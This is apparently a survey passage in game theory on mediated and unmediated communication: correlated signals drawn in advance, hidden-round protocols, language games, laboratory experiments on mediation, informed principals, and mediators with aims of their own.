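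A deadline can matter even more when the sender's preferences depend on her type in less regular ways. *Equilibria with communication in a job market example* (Forges, 1990) considers an employer deciding about a job candidate whose type is her taste for different mixes of tasks, not her ability. Whatever her taste, the candidate does much better in a conversation without a deadline than in any conversation with one. The conversation without a deadline alternates between steps in which the candidate reveals a little and lotteries that neither side can bias. Each step is worth taking only because more may follow. If both sides knew which round was the last, the plan for that round would fail, and so would the plans for the rounds before it.

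Even if they can talk without a deadline, the employer and the candidate cannot achieve every payoff that they could with a mediator. They can achieve the remaining payoffs if they can observe correlated signals before they talk.

### Signals drawn before the conversation

A small change makes talk as good as the mediator in the pigeon game at equal odds. Before the conversation, an outside source picks two different numbers at random from 1 to 4, an X-number and a Y-number, and tells the receiver both. It gives the sender a card that shows which number to send in each state. The card shows the Y-number for state B, and either the X-number or the Y-number, chosen by a fair coin flip, for state A. The receiver plays X or Y when he hears the matching number, and Z when he hears any other.

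As with the pigeon, the receiver hears the X-number half of the time in state A and never in state B, so he has the same reasons to comply. In state B the sender gets Y, her favourite. In state A she gets X if the card shows two different numbers. If it shows the same number twice, she knows that number leads to Y, but she doesn't know the X-number. A guess would lead to X with probability 1/3 and Z with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, the same as from Y. With more than four numbers, guessing would be strictly worse than Y.

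Salamanca's game needs only two messages, l and r. Forges describes how a source can draw instructions for both players that reproduce the mediated payoffs of 2.5 for the sender and 4.1 for the receiver:

| Probability | Sender's instructions | Receiver's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | type 1 sends r, type 2 sends l | j1 after l, j3 after r |
| 1/4 | type 1 sends r, type 2 sends l | j1 after l, j4 after r |
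| 1/2 | both types send r | j1 after l, j3 after r |

Type 1 always sends r, which leads to j3 with probability 3/4 and to j4 with probability 1/4. Type 2 gets j1 or j3 with probability 1/2 each, so both types face the same probabilities as with the mediator.

If a sender's instructions tell the two types to send different messages, she thinks r is equally likely to lead to j3 or j4. Sending r is then worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to her, the same as sending l, so she is willing to follow the instructions whatever her type. If her instructions tell both types to send r, she knows that r leads to j3, her favourite.

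If the receiver's instructions are to play j4 after r, he knows that only type 1 sends r, so j4 is his best action. If they are to play j3 after r, there is a 2/3 chance that both types send r. Type 1 then sends r with total probability 0.4, and type 2 with total probability 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4, so the types are equally likely after r and j3 is a best reply. Only type 2 sends l, and the receiver then plays j1.

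One message and signals of this sort can replace the mediator in every finite sender-receiver game. This 1985 result is behind Forges's theorem on repeated games. The general scheme works like the card in the pigeon game. The source gives the sender a secret code name for each of her types and, for each code name, a disguised recommendation with a password. She sends the code name, recommendation and password for her true type. The receiver has the key to the disguise and a list of valid passwords, so he learns which action to take but not which type the code name stands for. The sender cannot read the recommendation, and to replace it with another she would have to guess the password. Andreas Blume later proved a similar result for the model with bias b.

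The source in these schemes takes over part of the mediator's job, but Vida and Forges point out that, unlike the mediator, it learns nothing about anyone's type. It can send its signals before the players know their types, and it receives no messages afterwards. The players must still trust it to use the mediator's probabilities, which requires knowing the game and the prior, and to keep each player's instructions from the other. If the sender in the pigeon game saw the receiver's numbers, she would always send the X-number in state A.

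### Hiding the round that matters

The case in which both players have private information and both act remained open until Péter Vida solved it in 2006. This case is difficult because one player may learn what they need before the other does and then stop cooperating.

Vida and Forges illustrate this with a secret split between two players. Each player holds a 0 or a 1, and the right action for both is 0 if the digits match and 1 if they differ. Each player gets 3 if both are right and 0 if both are wrong. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other gets −2. Each digit comes with one of four codes, which the other player can check.

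A mediator can ask both players for their digits and codes, check them, and tell both players the right action. If a code is wrong, the mediator recommends random actions. A player who lies about the digit guesses the code correctly with probability 1/4. The liar then knows the right action while the other player is misled, and gets a payoff of 6. Otherwise the liar gets an average of (3 + 6 − 2 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The expected payoff from lying is about 2.81, less than the 3 from honesty.

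No conversation with a fixed number of rounds can achieve this, even with signals drawn in advance. In the last round that matters, at least one player may still depend on the other's message to learn the secret. The other can send a random message instead and still hear everything needed to choose the right action. A player who does this never gets less than 3 and sometimes gets more.

The solution is to hide which round matters. Before the conversation, the source secretly picks one round to be the real one. It gives the players disguised actions, labels and passwords for every round, and the conversation then runs as follows:

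1. Both players announce their types under secret code names.
2. In each later round, each player sends the other a disguised action and a label, with passwords that show that both come from the source.
3. The players compare labels. If these match, the round was the real one. The talk ends, and each player decodes the action they have received and plays it.
4. If the labels differ, the actions in that round were meaningless, and the players go on to the next.
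5. If a password is wrong, the player who notices stops the conversation and punishes the other.

Only after both have sent their messages do the players find out whether the round was real. A cheat will therefore probably be caught in a round that revealed nothing. In the example, suppose that each round has a probability z of being the real one and that there are m possible passwords. A player who sends a false message gets away with it with probability 1/m. If caught, that player gets 1.75 in a meaningless round, because the other then chooses an action at random, and at most 6 in the real round. The expected payoff from cheating is at most

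(1 − 1/m)(6z + 1.75(1 − z)) + 6/m.

With z = 1/4 and m = 17, this equals exactly 3, so a player gains nothing by cheating. On average, the real exchange then comes in the fourth round after the players have announced their code names.

Vida and Forges prove that this method reproduces essentially every communication equilibrium of every finite two-player game, provided each type gets strictly more than the other player could force it down to, so that the other player can punish it. The conversation has no deadline but ends with probability 1. A player may not want to carry out the threatened punishments. They become credible if every type does better with the mediator than in some Nash equilibrium, which the players can then use as the punishment.

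The players don't need the hidden round if each can always impose a bad outcome on the other, whatever the other has learned. They can instead exchange the recommended actions in a single round fixed in advance. Sealed envelopes also help. Each player prepares many, only one of which matters, and the players open the others to check them before they open the real one. Four rounds are then always enough, so players can do much more with messages they write now and reveal later than with ordinary talk.

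Other methods don't need the source but assume limits on what the players can compute. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin in 2000, and Urbano and Vila in 2002, used cryptography to let two players achieve correlated equilibria by talking. Abraham and colleagues show that the expected length of a two-player conversation must in general depend on the payoffs, even if the players can punish each other. They conclude that Urbano and Vila's method cannot be correct in general, because the length of its conversations does not depend on the payoffs. In the example above, the payoffs limit z. If the payoff from cheating were higher, the real round would have to be rarer and the conversation longer.

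### Words that only one side understands

The argument that two players can reach only lotteries over Nash equilibria assumes that both understand everything they hear. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) drops this assumption. Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which Pam chooses u or d and Leo chooses l or r. Each cell lists Pam's payoff first.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| u | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
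| d | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

With ordinary talk, the highest equal payoff the players can reach is 3.5 each, which they get by jointly tossing a coin to choose between (d, l) and (u, r). Now suppose that Pam is a doctor who speaks in medical terms and Leo is a lawyer who speaks in legal terms. Each understands the other's terms with probability 2/3, and each knows whether they understand the other but not whether the other understands them.

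Each player simultaneously sends one of two messages at random. A player who understands both messages can work out from the combination whether to play their part of (d, l) or (u, r). Pam plays u if she doesn't understand Leo's message, and Leo plays l if he doesn't understand hers. The cells (u, l), (u, r) and (d, l) then each occur with probability 1/3, so each player's expected payoff is (4 + 2 + 5)/3, or about 3.67.

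If Pam doesn't understand, she thinks Leo will play l with probability 2/3, which is the 1/3 chance that he doesn't understand her either plus half of the remaining 2/3. She expects 4 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 10/3 from u and 5 · 2/3 = 10/3 from d, so she is willing to play u. If she understands and the messages point to (u, r), Leo will play r with probability 2/3, so u is better. If they point to (d, l), he plays l whether he understands or not, so her best reply is d. The same reasoning applies to Leo.

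No outsider draws signals here, and whether one player understands a message is independent of whether the other does. Occasional incomprehension plays the role that the mediator's private messages played in Aumann's game, because a player who doesn't understand a message cannot tell what the other will do. Blume shows that a suitable language game can produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken. For other games, he gives conditions under which a few rounds of talk lead to some correlated equilibria that ordinary conversation cannot reach. Each player must know how likely the other is to understand, and the players must not learn each other's language as they talk.

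## Which achievable payoffs are reached in practice

A payoff is achievable if a mediator can produce it in some equilibrium, but the players may end up in a different equilibrium. This happens in the pigeon game if the receiver ignores the pigeon.

Koessler and Skreta show that, whatever device a mediator uses, the players can still reach any outcome they could reach without a mediator. For any Nash equilibrium of the original game, it is also an equilibrium for every player to send the same report whatever their type, and then to act as in the original equilibrium whatever the mediator recommends. The recommendations then carry no information about anyone's type, and nobody else responds to them, so no player gains by paying attention to them. The set of achievable payoffs therefore limits what can happen with a mediator but doesn't predict which payoffs the players will reach.

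### Mediated talk in the laboratory

In a 2019 draft, Blume and colleagues reported an experiment in which 456 students in Hong Kong played a game closely related to the pigeon game. States s and t are equally likely, and only the sender knows which holds. Each cell shows the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

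Without communication, the receiver plays R and each player expects 95. Direct talk can't improve on this, because if the receiver believed the sender, the sender would get 10 in state t by telling the truth and 80 by claiming s. The mediator in the experiment passes on "t" unchanged and turns "s" into "t" half of the time. If the sender is honest and the receiver plays L after "s" and R after "t", the sender expects 107.5 and the receiver 100.

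This rule is deliberately not the best one. If the mediator passed on "s" 70% of the time, both players would expect higher payoffs, but a receiver who heard "t" would be indifferent between R and C. Under the rule in the experiment, he expects 93.3 from R and 80 from C, so he has a clear reason to comply. The players could still ignore the mediator, and Blume and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium outcomes are the one where they do so and the one from the honest equilibrium.

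Each student was either a sender or a receiver for all 60 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The experiment had two versions of direct talk and three of mediated talk, which differed in whether the messages described the state or named an action. The table gives averages over the last ten rounds. The expected figures assume that senders always say "s" under direct talk and are honest under mediated talk.

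| | Direct, expected | Direct, observed | Mediated, expected | Mediated, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender in state s sends "s" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Sender in state t sends "t" | 0% | 12% | 100% | 75% |
| Receiver plays L in state s | 0% | 13% | 50% | 35% |
| Sender's payoff | 95 | 80.9 | 107.5 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's payoff | 95 | 85.6 | 100 | 90.4 |

With a mediator, most senders settled on the honest equilibrium, and the rate of honesty was high from the start and stayed high. Under direct talk, 39% of senders in state t were honest in the first ten rounds, but most of them stopped once they saw that honesty lowered their payoffs.

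Both players earned about 5 points more with the mediator than without, but both fell short of their equilibrium payoffs. Receivers could have averaged 95 in either condition by playing R every time. Under direct talk they earned less than the 90 points that R guarantees in both states.

Some mistakes with the mediator can't be justified by any belief about the sender. Receivers who heard "t" played C 23% of the time, even though R is always better after that message. The mediator turns half of all "s" messages into "t", so the chance of state s after "t" is at least 1/3 whatever the sender does. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated the mediator as if it passed on every message unchanged, which would also explain why some senders lied in state t. The other players' behaviour remains sensible as long as fewer than two-ninths of players make this mistake.

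The 2019 draft reports that the choice of language did not affect how people ended up playing. In the version published in 2023, Blume and colleagues find that mediation helps with several languages that fit the mediator's rule but fails with one that doesn't.

Words could matter if the mediator instead passes on "s" unchanged and garbles "t". The helpful equilibrium still exists, but the sender has to say "t" in state s and "s" in state t. Players who start from the literal meanings never reach this equilibrium. A receiver who expects honesty plays C after "t" and R after "s", so the sender says "s" in both states and the message becomes uninformative. Under the revelation principle, the names of messages are irrelevant, and both mediators can achieve the same payoffs. Blume and colleagues report that several standard criteria for choosing among equilibria, including Pareto efficiency, gave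 the same prediction in their experiment, but the players followed the literal meanings instead.

Blume and colleagues report a similar result from another of their experiments, on Warner's survey method. They paid people for truthful answers, with rewards too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning but large enough once a random device garbled the answers. Garbling made people more honest, but their behaviour was closer to equilibria in which only some people tell the truth than to the one in which everyone does. This undermines the method, because a surveyor who assumes that everyone is honest will misjudge how common the embarrassing trait is.

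### A mediator in a laboratory dispute

The dispute model of Hörner and colleagues is a harder test because both players have private information. Each knows only their own strength, and they either divide a prize or fight over it. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) ran this model in the lab with 144 subjects, most of them undergraduates in New York. It was still a working paper when Blume and colleagues cited it in 2024. The players had 100 points to divide. War reduced this to 70, which went entirely to the stronger player or was split equally if both had the same strength.

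In half of the sessions, each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong, and in the other half a 1/3 chance. In every session, the subjects played 20 rounds in which they sent each other messages and then made demands, and 20 rounds with a computer as mediator. The computer used the rule that is best for peace in theory, and a screen displayed this rule throughout. The subjects also played 30 rounds in groups of three, with one acting as mediator. Human mediators earned 60 if both players accepted their proposal, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 if they refused to mediate.

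| Chance of strength | | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Weak players who admit it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| 1/2 | Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | Weak players who admit it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| 1/3 | Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit weakness to a computer mediator as to their opponents. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than when players talked directly, and it was significantly rarer with human mediators.

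Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to the game having many equilibria. Even with the computer's rule fixed, they find equilibria in which weak players are honest with any probability from 0 to 1. The chance of peace varies widely among these equilibria, and theorists single out the most peaceful one.

That equilibrium is also fragile when the chance of strength is 1/2, because a strong player who reports honestly is only just willing to accept an equal split. The computer proposes the split to him with probability 1/2 if his opponent also reports strength and 3/8 if the opponent reports weakness. If everyone is honest, the odds that his opponent is strong, given that proposal, are therefore 4 to 3. Accepting gains him 15 against a strong opponent, because war would bring 35, and loses him 20 against a weak one, because war would bring 70. At those odds, the expected gain equals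 the expected loss.

A strong player should reject an equal split if even one weak player in a hundred claims to be strong, because his opponent is then more likely to be weak. He should also reject it if he expects other strong players to do so, because his acceptance then matters only against weak opponents. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which everyone is honest but strong players reject every equal split. It has a 56% chance of peace, compared with 87.5% in the best equilibrium.

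The subjects did not fully follow this logic. Strong players who had reported their strength accepted an equal split 64% of the time, although most of them would have earned slightly more by fighting. This made peace more common than it would have been in equilibrium. Under the same rule, the equilibrium in which weak players are as honest as they were in the laboratory leads to peace only about a third of the time.

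When the chance of strength is 1/3, the problem is that some strong players claim to be weak. The computer never proposes an equal split to a strong player who reports honestly, so he has no such offer to reject. But a strong player gets 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one whether he reports honestly or claims to be weak and then fights. About three in ten reports by strong players were false, and these usually led to war.

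Casella and colleagues show that most mistakes reduced players' payoffs only slightly. Given how the others played, more than 90% of subjects lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff when they played as strong players, and 64% did when they played as weak players. They also reject the hypothesis that people chose at random. Their data give little support to the explanation that strong players accepted equal splits out of caution, because these players were not consistently cautious in other parts of the experiment.

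A mediator can make its plan more robust to lying by accepting a lower chance of peace. If each player has a 1/2 chance of being strong, the mediator could always propose a 70 to 30 split when one player claims to be strong and the other weak, and propose an equal split one time in five when both claim to be strong. The best chance of peace then falls from 87.5% to 80%. But a strong player who is offered an equal split now knows that his opponent also claimed to be strong. If other strong players are honest and accept equal splits, he is willing to accept too unless more than three-quarters of weak players lie. Casella and colleagues did not test this rule, but they suggest that a rule with some slack in its constraints could do better in practice.

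Some optimal devices are less sensitive to lies. With the half-reliable pigeon, the receiver is also only just willing to play Y when no pigeon comes. But if the sender sometimes makes a mistake in either state, the absence of a pigeon becomes stronger evidence of state A, which makes the receiver more willing to play Y. In the dispute, lies by weak players make strong players less willing to follow the mediator's recommendation.

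### When an informed player chooses the device

One way to narrow down the possible outcomes is to ask who would choose the device. The outcomes that remain depend on what that person knows, because their choice can reveal their private information.

Suppose the states in the pigeon game are equally likely and the sender picks the device before she learns the state. Her choice then reveals nothing about the state. If she picks no device, the receiver plays Y and her expected payoff is 1, so she would never pick the device at the worst corner of the pentagon, which gives her 7/8. But if she picks after learning the state, the receiver may treat a refusal as a sign of state B and play Z, so she would rather accept the device.

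Koessler and Skreta model this second situation. The informed player, or principal, chooses a device. The other players see this choice, everyone reports to the device, and the game continues as before. Players can communicate only through the device, and every combination of types is possible. An informed communication equilibrium is an outcome that can arise when every choice, including the choice of device, is optimal given beliefs that are consistent with the earlier choices.

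In equilibrium, all types of the principal can choose the same device, because the device's recommendations can convey anything that different choices would have revealed (Myerson 1983). The choice therefore conveys information only if it is unexpected.

The main theorem states that a communication equilibrium is an informed one exactly when it meets their version of interim individual rationality for the principal. There must be some belief about the principal's type, and some Nash equilibrium of the game without communication under that belief, that gives no type of the principal more than the device does. The proof has two short parts:

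- The principal can always choose a device that sends the same message whatever the reports. This amounts to silence, so the others will play a Nash equilibrium under whatever belief the choice gives them. If some type gained from this under every such belief and equilibrium, the original device would not survive.
- If the condition holds, the others can respond to any unexpected device by adopting that belief, ignoring the device and playing that Nash equilibrium. No type then gains by choosing it.

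The second part relies on the equilibria in which players ignore the mediator. Because these equilibria exist, we cannot reliably predict that players will use the mediator, but they also deter the principal from switching to another device.

The condition can rule out the device that is best for the principal on average. In an example from Koessler and Skreta, a promoter of a new technology is of type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 otherwise. Type 1 gets 3 if a certain customer adopts the technology, type 2 gets 1 if she doesn't, and otherwise they get 0. She adopts only if she believes the probability of type 1 is at most 1/2. Without communication she doesn't adopt, so the promoter's average payoff is 1/4.

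The best device has the customer adopt with probability 1/3 if the promoter's type is 1, and always if it is 2. The two types then expect payoffs of 1 and 0, for an average of 3/4 when weighted by the types' probabilities. The device deters the promoter from lying by coordinating two other customers, whose choices hurt him if he lies.

A type 2 promoter would prefer silence unless he expected the customer to adopt anyway. But if silence led her to adopt, type 1 would choose it too, to get 3 instead of 1, so no belief deters both types from silence. The only remaining payoffs are 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. The promoter therefore loses two-thirds of his average payoff because he already knows his type when he chooses.

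In other games, the condition rules out nothing. These include the pigeon game at equal odds; the dispute model, where the threat of war is bad enough for every type; and games such as Salamanca's, where the sender wants the same actions whatever her type.

### Mediators with aims of their own

A mediator who commits to a rule may choose it to serve her own interests. *Communication mediation and duality* considers such mediators, including lobbyists and middle managers, and notes that, by the revelation principle, they act as if they were picking the communication equilibrium that gives them the highest payoff. The mediator's interests determine which payoffs she aims for without changing the set of achievable payoffs.

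Suppose the mediator in the pigeon game, again at equal odds, earns a fee whenever the receiver plays X. She will use the device that is best for the sender in state A, because that device also recommends X most often. Both players then get more on average than they would without a mediator.

If the mediator earns the fee when the receiver plays Z instead, she will use the device at the worst corner for the sender, where the receiver plays Z with probability 3/8. The receiver never loses by having a mediator, because he can always ignore her and play Y, but the sender does lose in this case.

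In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022), information passes through a chain of mediators with different objectives. Each one sees the rule the previous one chose and then decides what to pass on.

Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, studies a sender and a mediator who choose their rules without seeing each other's choice. The sender, who doesn't know the state, commits to a test whose results depend on it. The mediator can only blur those results before they reach the receiver.

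In this model the sender never gains from having a mediator, because she could have chosen a blurred test herself. The pigeon helps its sender only because she knows the state and can't commit to randomising. As the interests of the sender and the mediator diverge, the only equilibrium left is soon one in which the receiver learns nothing. The receiver can still gain if the mediator wants more disclosure than the sender does but less than full disclosure. The mediator can't add information, so the receiver learns more only if the sender chooses a more revealing test than she would have chosen alone.

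Kosenko uses credit ratings to illustrate his model, though real ratings match it only in part. In 2007, the agencies gave their top rating to 60% of structured financial products but to less than 1% of corporate issues. Of 30 top-rated products that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 had fallen to "junk" by 2008. Kosenko suggests that ratings convey little when agencies can only process the information issuers give them, and proposes that regulators require agencies to run their own tests.
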